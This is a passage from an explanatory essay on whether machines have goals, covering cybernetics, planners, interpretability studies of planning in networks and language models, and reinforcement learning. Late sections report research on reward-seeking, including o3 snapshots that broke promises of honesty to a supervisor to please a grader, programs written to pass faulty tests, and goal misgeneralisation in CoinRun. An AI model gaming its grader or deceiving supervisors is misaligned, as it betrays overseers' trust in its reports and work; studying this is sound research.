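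The homeostat comes closer than a thermostat to having a functional want, because it keeps or drops a setting according to whether the setting works. But the selection is crude, since it happens only after a failure and each new setting is random.

### Taylor's criticism and the marble in the bowl

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues had offered. They had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor pointed out that by this definition a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also noted that they defined a goal as a "correlation" with another object or event but never said what a correlation was.

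Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their paper. They described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. Taylor could accept that the man is in the same danger either way and still hold that only the driver has a purpose. But his own account of purpose relied on belief and desire in a very broad sense. He thought that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if the man had never considered the matter. If belief and desire require so little, it is harder to be sure that the guided car has neither.

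Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Every process ends up somewhere, and an observer could call any end state the goal. The heater helps to answer this. If the room loses 1 degree between measurements, it settles at 18 degrees, where the heater adds exactly what the room loses, and an observer who took the final state for the goal would say 18. If the loss grows to 2 degrees, the room settles at 16, and if the loss stops, the room climbs towards 20. A target of 20 and the rule about halving the gap predict all three results, whereas treating the final state as the goal predicts none of them.

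A marble in a bowl is a harder case. It rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it, and it returns after a push, so it seems to have both plasticity and persistence. Yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes "wantlike" behaviour to thermostats and amoebas but not to a rock rolling downhill. Most people would draw the line in the same place, but that line needs a justification.

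Rosenblueth and colleagues could say that the marble's behaviour is passive. They counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the thing itself supplies the energy. The marble uses energy that someone gave it by lifting it. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird rides on energy in the air, and a vulture gliding down towards a carcass surely has a goal.

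The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for the difference in how a system's parts relate to each other. His conditions for a goal-directed system come to roughly this:

1. The system has several variables that together determine whether it is in the goal state.
2. If one variable changes in a way that would take the system out of that state, others change to compensate, at least within certain limits.
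3. The variables are independent, in the sense that the laws of nature alone would allow any combination of their values at a given moment.

A warm-blooded animal meets all three conditions. When the air turns cold, the animal shivers and the blood vessels in its skin narrow, but no law of nature ties a given air temperature to a given amount of shivering. The marble fails the third condition because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back, so the force isn't a separate thing that compensates for the distance.

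A critic can reply that wiring fixes a heater's output just as firmly as the bowl's shape fixes the force on the marble. An electrician can cross the wires, but a metalworker can also hammer the bowl into a dome. A clearer difference is that the heater acts on a measurement, which can be wrong. If someone holds a candle under the heater's sensor, the heater stays off and the room goes cold. The marble can't go wrong in this way because its motion doesn't depend on a measurement of where the bottom is.

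The candle also shows that Taylor was partly right. Strictly speaking, the heater holds the temperature at its sensor, and people say it holds the temperature of the room because that is what they bought it to do. Human purposes affect which description we choose, but not what the heater does when someone lights the candle.

### McShea's directing fields

In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea asked what physical arrangement produces persistence and plasticity. He argued that every goal-directed system consists of a small thing moving inside a larger one that directs it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that a ship sends into the water around it. Wherever the torpedo starts or drifts, that sound can turn it back towards the ship. Cells in an embryo find their places inside chemical gradients in much the same way. On this account, a goal-directed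 system seems to be drawn towards a future state but is directed by something larger that surrounds it in the present.

McShea applied the idea to computers in *Machine wanting* (2013), which opens with an argument against wanting in one kind of machine:

1. A want is a physical thing or event, not an idea or a proposition.
2. A chain of pure logic can end only in propositions.
3. So a machine that runs on pure logic will never want anything.

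The argument comes from David Hume, who held that no set of facts implies that anyone should care about them. McShea's *Teleology* gives the example of a purely logical being that sees a bear charging. The being infers that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing because it doesn't care.

This seems right about inference, but it has little bearing on the machines people actually build. A computer that runs a heater doesn't have to infer that it should care about the cold. Its circuits turn a measured temperature gap into an electric current, a physical event that warms the room. McShea also doesn't claim that computers can never want. He thinks the larger structure could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants, although he suspects that physical containment works better and may require new hardware. McShea and Babcock later used the theory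 to question any sharp division between systems that can intend, seek or prefer and systems that cannot.

McShea extends the theory to people by suggesting that a want is a large, slow field in the brain that steers smaller and faster thoughts. In his example, a man sets out to post a letter, stops to pick up the newspaper, takes a phone call in the car and finds the road closed, but still gets to the post office. McShea says he is speculating, and his evidence is mostly that feelings seem large from the inside and change slowly.

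His theory also has trouble with the marble, which moves inside a larger structure that keeps returning it to the same place. McShea might reply that the marble has too little freedom of its own. He requires a balance between direction from above and freedom to wander, and he denies that a helium atom in a balloon is goal-directed, even though the balloon carries it along. But he doesn't say how much freedom is enough. If a sandbank lies between a torpedo and a ship, following the ship's sound will lead the torpedo into the sandbank. When the road is closed, the man with the letter drives away from the post office for a while to reach it, and a field that always pulls him towards it doesn't explain how he does that.

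### What feedback lacks

We can explain how the heater, the torpedo and the homeostat hold to their targets without supposing that any of them has a mind. Someone who says that machines have no purposes because purpose requires a mind must therefore mean, as people usually do, something more by "purpose" than holding to a target through disturbances.

People who think goal-directedness takes more than feedback often have foresight in mind. A heater that works by feedback alone starts to warm a room only after it has cooled, because until then there is no gap between the room's temperature and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues treated prediction as a further class of behaviour. An amoeba, as far as anyone could tell, just follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The anti-aircraft device that Wiener and Bigelow worked on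 was likewise meant to predict where a plane would be.

A creature with purposes can usually choose among means. The heater can do only one thing, so it has no choice to make. The homeostat had hundreds of thousands of settings but could not compare two of them without trying both. Trying a bad setting is harmless when the machine is a set of magnets on a bench. Ashby thought that an adaptive pilot of this kind could safely be connected to an aeroplane's ailerons at random, but the plane would lose height with each bad setting, so the pilot could try only as many as the height allowed.

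The targets also came from outside the machines. Somebody turns the heater's dial to 20, and Ashby built the homeostat so that its settings changed whenever a magnet strayed too far from the centre. He knew how easily such a target could be changed. If a machine moves towards bright light, a red filter in front of its sensor will make it move towards red places and avoid green ones, and a green filter will do the opposite.

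Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground the goals of living things in self-maintenance, much as Heylighen does, so the standard of success comes from the organism. A cat can also come to want a particular armchair, a goal not set by its genes or its owner, whereas the heater holds 20 degrees until somebody turns the dial.

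## Planning from predicted results

Unlike a heater, a planner predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that lead to its goal. It needs a description of the present state, a goal, a list of actions with their effects, and a way to search for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal.

One early planner was STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used to control a wheeled robot called Shakey. The program represents the world as a collection of logical formulas, one of which might state that a certain box is in a certain room (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). The goal is another formula. The program looks for a series of actions that would turn the collection into one from which it can prove the goal. Using means-ends analysis, it compares the goal with the present state and looks for an action that would remove a difference between them. If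 that action isn't possible yet, its missing conditions become goals too.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe a second program, PLANEX, that supervised the robot as it carried out the plan in real rooms. They also enabled the system to generalise a plan, save it and later use the whole plan as a single action.

### The key and the door

Suppose a robot stands in a hall, and an engineer stores the goal "the robot is in the laboratory". A locked door separates the hall from the laboratory. The key is in an office, and there is a long way round through a courtyard. The robot's memory holds these actions:

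| Action | Possible when | Result | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the office | the robot is in the hall | the robot is in the office | 2 |
| Pick up the key | the robot and the key are in the office | the robot has the key | 1 |
| Walk back to the hall | the robot is in the office | the robot is in the hall | 2 |
| Unlock the door | the robot is in the hall and has the key | the door is unlocked | 1 |
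| Go through the door | the robot is in the hall and the door is unlocked | the robot is in the laboratory | 1 |
| Go round by the courtyard | the robot is in the hall | the robot is in the laboratory | 10 |

The search keeps a list of situations the robot could reach and the number of steps each would take, and always continues from the one that takes the fewest. From the hall, the robot could reach the office in 2 steps or the laboratory in 10, so the search continues from the office. The robot could have the key after 3 steps, return to the hall with it after 5, unlock the door after 6 and reach the laboratory after 7. Nothing left on the list takes fewer steps, so the search stops and the robot sets off for the office.

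The goal doesn't mention the key, and the program contains no instruction to fetch it. The robot fetches the key because, according to the table, it will then reach the laboratory three steps sooner. The key is an instrumental goal, meaning one sought because it helps achieve another. Whether some things, such as staying in operation, would help with almost any goal is more disputed. The robot also begins by walking away from the door, whereas a machine that only reduced its distance to the laboratory would end up pressed against the door.

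Now suppose the engineer deletes the line that places the key in the office. Picking up the key is no longer possible, so the search returns the 10-step courtyard route. The goal is the same, but the robot acts differently.

Next she restores the key and changes only the goal. If the goal is "the robot is in the office", the robot walks 2 steps and stops. If the goal is "the door is unlocked", it fetches the key, unlocks the door and stays in the hall. If the goal is "the robot is in the laboratory and the door is locked", it goes round by the courtyard even though the key is available, because unlocking the door would make the second half of the goal false.

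The stored goal is a functional want because the robot chooses its actions by whether they lead to what the goal describes. The engineer knows where the goal is in the robot's memory, and can read it, overwrite it and work out from the new goal what the robot will do, without changing the search or the table. Someone can also find and turn the heater's dial, but that only makes the heater do more or less of the same thing. Changing the planner's goal changes which kinds of things the robot does, because the robot uses the goal together with what its memory holds about keys and doors.

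*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that this combination of goals with knowledge of the world may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for it in rats by moving the water that a rat has briefly learned to find in a maze and seeing whether the rat stops going to the old place. Deleting the key is a similar test, since a robot with a fixed routine for fetching keys would still go to the office.

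The test works only if the robot's memory is up to date. If a cleaner takes the key and nobody records it, the robot will walk to the office for nothing. Its description of the world is wrong, but it has the same goal as before.

### Search in games

Chess has too many possible sequences of moves to list, so a chess planner has to choose which ones to consider. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a neural network to make this choice. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero follows the same design, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes in some detail.

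The network has two outputs. The policy output marks the moves that look worth exploring, and the value output predicts how the game will end. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible continuations, most often exploring moves that the policy output rates highly or that have led to promising positions so far. The value output scores the positions that the search reaches. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has visited most. Training then shifts the policy output towards the visit counts and the value output towards the actual result of the game, so the network learns to suggest immediately moves that the search found only after many visits.

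The engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of its games, just as the engineer gave the robot its table. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of how its actions change a game and used that model to run the same kind of search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites MuZero as an example of a system that picks actions based on their predicted long-run consequences.

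AlphaZero's goal is still partly explicit, because its designers made a win count as good. But it would be harder to change than the robot's. If someone reversed the scores during the search, the policy output would still direct many visits to the moves the network had learned to favour when winning was good. Removing that bias would require retraining the network.

### Planning that nobody programmed

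MuZero's designers programmed the search, and the network learned the model. Other networks have neither a search program nor a built-in model, so researchers have to look for signs of planning in their activations, the numbers that their layers compute.

Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone. They would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

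The experimenters began with linear probes, simple programs that try to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the player's path. The probes were far more accurate when they used the network's activations than when they used the board alone, so the activations held information about moves the network had not yet made. Together, the predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some routes changed when the first attempt was blocked, and the routes became more accurate when the experimenters made the network wait five steps before moving.

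A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues next altered the network's activations. They made 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections) with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network takes the short route. They added the activation pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. The network then took the long route and still solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random patterns of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases. Rerouting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% for random patterns.

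Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design and found where it stores its plans. The network keeps many grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means the network will push a box on that square in a particular direction. The weights between channels lengthen a path one square at a time. When the path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last part, so another path can replace it.

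When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the 59 plan-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also used their account of the mechanism to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After they multiplied the path-lengthening weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

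These experiments demonstrate planning in networks that play one game. They changed the plan but not the goal, since the rerouted network still put the boxes on the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mark where the targets are, but neither team found a single entry, like the one in the robot's memory, that an engineer could overwrite to change the network's goal. Bush and colleagues also left open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

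In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had already found signs of look-ahead in Leela's network with the tree search switched off. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were less likely to be solvable by rules of thumb. They slightly changed each puzzle's position, for instance by adding a piece, and copied activations from the network's run on the changed position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

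In the network's middle layers, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Altering it reduced the network's confidence in the correct first move by enough to lower 50% to 13%, while altering the most sensitive of the ordinary squares would lower 50% only to about 37%. Information passes between squares through attention, which sets how much each square draws on every other. Jenner and colleagues zeroed one attention value out of about 1.5 million, which carried information from the second move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced confidence in the correct first move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

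Sandmann and colleagues later found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers had the right answer but its final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead worked normally, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play over sacrifices and attacks. In 97% of the cases, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the one after the move it chose. When they pushed the activations away from the preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So finding a plan inside a network is not enough to predict its behaviour, because a learned preference may override it.

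### Rhymes chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. Because a language model writes one piece of text at a time, they first guessed that it would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

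The researchers' method splits a network's activity into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", the model wrote a line to suit that word. In 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only when made at the line break.

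While writing a line of a poem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had something close to a functional want. An internal state represented how the line should end and affected the model's choice of words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some. They got a satisfying account of the model's workings for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

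Later studies disagree about how common this is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report it in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only a billion weights. They took the average difference between activations on lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, and added it at the end of the first line. The models then tended to rhyme with the new sound, and the earlier words of the second line changed as well. When the researchers used the same method on questions, steering a model towards an answer that begins with a consonant, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

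Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used a stricter test and found less planning. It required that an internal state both cause the planned word and shape the earlier words to fit it. In the Qwen-3 family, the model with 14 billion weights usually wrote "an" when "accountant" was coming, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Deleting the features for the planned word made the larger models worse at choosing "an". But in rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom shaped a line to suit its rhyme.

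Some of the disagreement may come from where the experimenters intervened. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. Replacing its activations at the line break with those from another poem switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The effect was near zero in the others because they kept using the last word of the first line. Altering activations at that word may change the sound the model has to match, which isn't clearly a plan. The results with "a" and "an" are harder to explain this way.

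Maar and colleagues also quote a sceptical argument that a system taking constant time over each piece of text "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A fixed amount of computation does limit how far ahead a model can work things out in one step, but it doesn't prevent a model from choosing a rhyme one line ahead, and the Sokoban network plans with a fixed amount of computation per move. A language model can also spend many steps on a problem by writing out its reasoning.

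These models are all small by the standards of late 2026. Planning increased with model size in the studies by Maar and colleagues and by Hanna and Ameisen, so the leading models probably plan more, but this is an extrapolation.

### Whether capable agents must model their world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and the machine can keep sensing and reacting to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general agents must have an internal model.

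The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent's goal may be up to *n* sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

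Given such an agent, a procedure can recover an estimate of every transition probability from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, and by at most 0.075 if it can handle 101.

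In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two goals: having the door open at most 30 times in 100 presses, or having it open more than 30 times. A competent agent has to choose the likelier one. By repeating the offer with numbers other than 30, the observer can find where the agent's choice changes, which shows roughly how often the button works.

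The bound is weak for rare events, which an imperfect agent may never need to learn. It also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. So a heater, which has a single target and pursues only immediate results, is not a counterexample to the theorem.

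They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, agents that see only part of the state, and less general agents. The estimates are worse for agents that act partly at random.

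In 1970, W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, and Roger Conant published a similar-sounding theorem that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a good controller's behaviour is deterministic, and a machine that always does the same thing would meet that condition. Their own theorem goes much further and shows that the agent's choices contain the information. It doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan, or that any separate part of the agent holds it, as the robot's table does.

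Experiments on a system's internals can supply some of the missing evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on a language model that had to reach a goal in a grid. The researchers decoded the model's internal map of the grid, which was often inaccurate, and compared the model's moves with the best moves for that map. The moves were broadly consistent with the map, so some apparent mistakes made sense given where the model had placed itself and the goal.

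### Search as calculation

Someone can accept all these results and still argue that search is only calculation and doesn't amount to wanting. The robot adds 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, gets 7 and finds that 7 is less than 10.

The objection that the robot's search is only calculation may well be right if it is about felt wants. But people usually offer it to show that the robot has no goal of any kind. That doesn't follow, because a process can be a calculation and also select actions by their outcomes, as the robot's search plainly does. A payroll program calculates too, but it doesn't select what to do by whether that would bring about some result. Calling both programs "only calculation" hides this difference. The objection would also count against people, since Bush and colleagues note that their definition of planning resembles the one neuroscientists use for brains.

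A better version of the objection is that the entry "the robot is in the laboratory" has only derived meaning, like ink on a page, because engineers read it that way. This has some force against the robot, whose engineer chose the label, but much less against the Sokoban network. Nobody assigned the network's channels to directions or boxes, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to discover what each one did. They tested their labels by altering the channels and checking whether the network's next move changed as expected.

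The critic is right that nothing seems to be at stake for the robot, which is no worse off if the search finds no route. But someone can accept this and still expect to find the robot in the laboratory whenever there is a key in the office.

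## Reinforcement learning and the goals it produces

The engineer could look up the robot's goal because she had typed it into the robot's memory. In reinforcement learning, people choose only a reward, so they have to find out what goal the trained system has, if it has one.

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly acts and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes whatever came before a high score more likely to happen again. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this works for language models. The model writes several complete attempts at the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

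When engineers train a model by imitation, the examples limit what it can learn. When they train it with rewards, it is limited by what the reward function can score as good. Rewards can also strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. *What Broke & Why* reports experiments in which reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on first attempts by about two points, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model had mostly become more consistent in using methods it already had.

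### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. One delivers a food pellet and pays a reward of 1, and the other delivers sugar water and pays 0.6. For each lever the machine keeps an estimate of what a press is worth, called Q, which starts at 0. After each press it updates the estimate for that lever:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means "becomes" and r is the reward. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. If α is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway.

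| Presses so far | Estimate for the pellet lever | Estimate for the sugar-water lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.525 |

The heater that closes half the gap to 20 degrees follows the same arithmetic, but it warms the room to close the gap, while the lever machine changes its own estimate.

The machine will now press the pellet lever whenever it follows its estimates. During training, it must also press a lever at random now and then. If it had started with the sugar water and always followed its estimates, it would have compared that lever's 0.3 with the pellet lever's 0, kept pressing the same lever and never found the pellets.

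Now suppose the pellets go bad, so that a pellet is worth 0, and the machine gets no further practice. Its estimates are still 0.875 for pellets and 0.525 for sugar water, so it presses the pellet lever. It has a record of how much reward pressing brought but not of what pressing produced, so it can't use the information that the pellets are bad. One more press would correct its choice, since a reward of 0 would halve the pellet estimate to 0.4375, below the estimate for sugar water. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take five presses.

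A different machine learns that one lever delivers pellets and the other sugar water, and it uses the same update rule to learn what each is worth. After three presses of each lever, it has the same numbers and behaves the same way. But when the pellets go bad, it changes their value from 0.875 to 0, compares that with 0.525 for sugar water, and presses the sugar-water lever at once.

The two machines behave alike until the value of an outcome changes, so changing that value is a good way to tell them apart. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used it on rats in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and then, with the lever out of reach, made some of them ill after eating that food. When the lever came back, it delivered no food, so the rats could learn nothing new by pressing it. The rats whose food had become unpleasant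 pressed less, which means their pressing depended on what they expected to get.

Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes in this test and habitual if it doesn't. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing after the devaluation, so an action can begin as goal-directed and become a habit.

The machine that predicts outcomes has a functional want, because it chooses a lever for what it will deliver. The machine that stores only estimates is more like Ashby's homeostat, which also had to try a setting to learn whether it worked. The planner with the key would easily pass the devaluation test, because its route changed as soon as its goal did.

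### Reinforcement learning as a basis for agency

Engineers call systems trained with rewards "agents" but seldom use the word for systems trained by supervised learning, which compares each output with a supplied correct answer. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this usage marks a real difference. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he finds that both kinds of system meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. He thinks they differ because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they are good for.

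When a system is trained to label chest X-rays by supervised learning, the procedure compares each of its labels with a doctor's. What happens to the patients afterward has no effect on the training. If the procedure instead rewarded the system whenever a patient recovered, it would strengthen labels because of their effects on patients.

By this standard the lever machine with two stored estimates is an agent, though a very simple one. Butlin has also argued that systems that search ahead through a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This roughly matches the distinction between habit and goal-directed action that devaluation experiments test.

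How a system was trained is an imperfect guide to what it does. The network in Leela Chess Zero learned partly by imitating its own search, yet it looks ahead. Butlin could reply that the search it imitated was choosing moves by their results. But then a system can become goal-directed by imitating something that already is, and a language model that learns to imitate the writing of people with goals might become somewhat goal-directed too. So even if reinforcement learning is a good reason to call a system an agent, the lack of it isn't a good reason to deny that a system is one.

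### Whether the reward becomes the goal

A system trained with rewards does not necessarily want reward. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx points out that theories of agency require reward to be both a simple signal that drives learning and the thing of basic value that the agent tries to obtain. In the lever machine, reward is only the learning signal. The machine compares estimates formed from past rewards, and nothing in it represents the reward process itself.

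Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) extends this point to much more capable systems. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such systems by default.

Turner's main example is an AI that puts trash in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver the reward. When the reward arrives, the network is probably processing trash and bins, so the reward strengthens the computations that recognise trash and pick it up. Later the AI becomes capable enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, given that no reward has ever strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward. If it cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing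 it repeatedly would train it to press buttons instead.

Training selects the systems that get the most reward, but this doesn't show that they pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training also favours agents that go to red things. Turner adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that pursue this above everything else.

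Some theorems guarantee that a learning procedure will arrive at the policy with the most reward, assuming that the system tries everything. A robot that tried every action in the physical world would soon destroy itself. A person doesn't become addicted to a drug merely because it would be very rewarding, since she has to take it first. Likewise, the lever machine won't learn to seek the pellets if it never tries them.

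Turner limits his argument mainly to training that adjusts a policy directly, and he says he had not analysed training that starts from an already trained language model. This gap matters because engineers now usually start from such a model, and one that has read a lot about tests and grading may be able to reason about rewards before it receives any.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He expects that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so training will tend to produce it. Suppose automatic tests score a system on 100 programming tasks, and on three of them the tests wrongly reject correct programs. A system that always writes correct programs can pass 97 at most, while one that writes whatever the tests accept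 can pass all 100, which gives it a small but consistent advantage.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, applied the same reasoning to human ratings, where a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes replied that a slight advantage may not be decisive, because other features of training can favour a policy that scores a little lower. A system that already cares about the task and understands its own situation may also avoid experiences that would change its goals.

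Much therefore depends on whether models reason about the reward often enough for training to strengthen that reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honest work, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

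Researchers generated thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader favours a certain behaviour and that another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, favours the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows which party's preferences the model follows. To check the method, the researchers first trained models to please a particular party. The method identified the right party each time in a set of short programming tasks.

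Højmark and colleagues tested snapshots of o3 from a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

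The 87% rate was close to the late snapshot's rate before it learned anything from the documents. The 9% is striking because it means that the model usually left the task unfinished once it believed that the reward lay elsewhere. This comes close to Turner's own test for a reward optimiser, with the grader's approval in place of the reward signal, and it supports Christiano's expectation that more training would push models in this direction. However, the documents may have influenced the models in ways that the researchers didn't control for, and a model that follows the grader on coding tasks may not do so elsewhere.

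A reward-seeking model can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that it must follow every instruction to score well.

### The coin at the end of the level

Turner's argument implies that a system may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The experiments used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

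The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them to pursue something other than what the training rewarded. An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a failure of ability instead.

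An agent that runs past a coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a repetition of the experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference is so small that it may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In a normal level, running to the right looks the same as running to the end wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so the part of the system that chose actions tended to the right. Another part, the critic, estimates how good a situation is, much as Q does for a lever. Its estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. Neither part had learned to favour the coin, and because the two parts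 favoured different things, it may be a mistake to look for one goal in such a system.

In another experiment, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the mazes instead had twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal, useful for opening chests, but training had strengthened it as though it mattered in itself.

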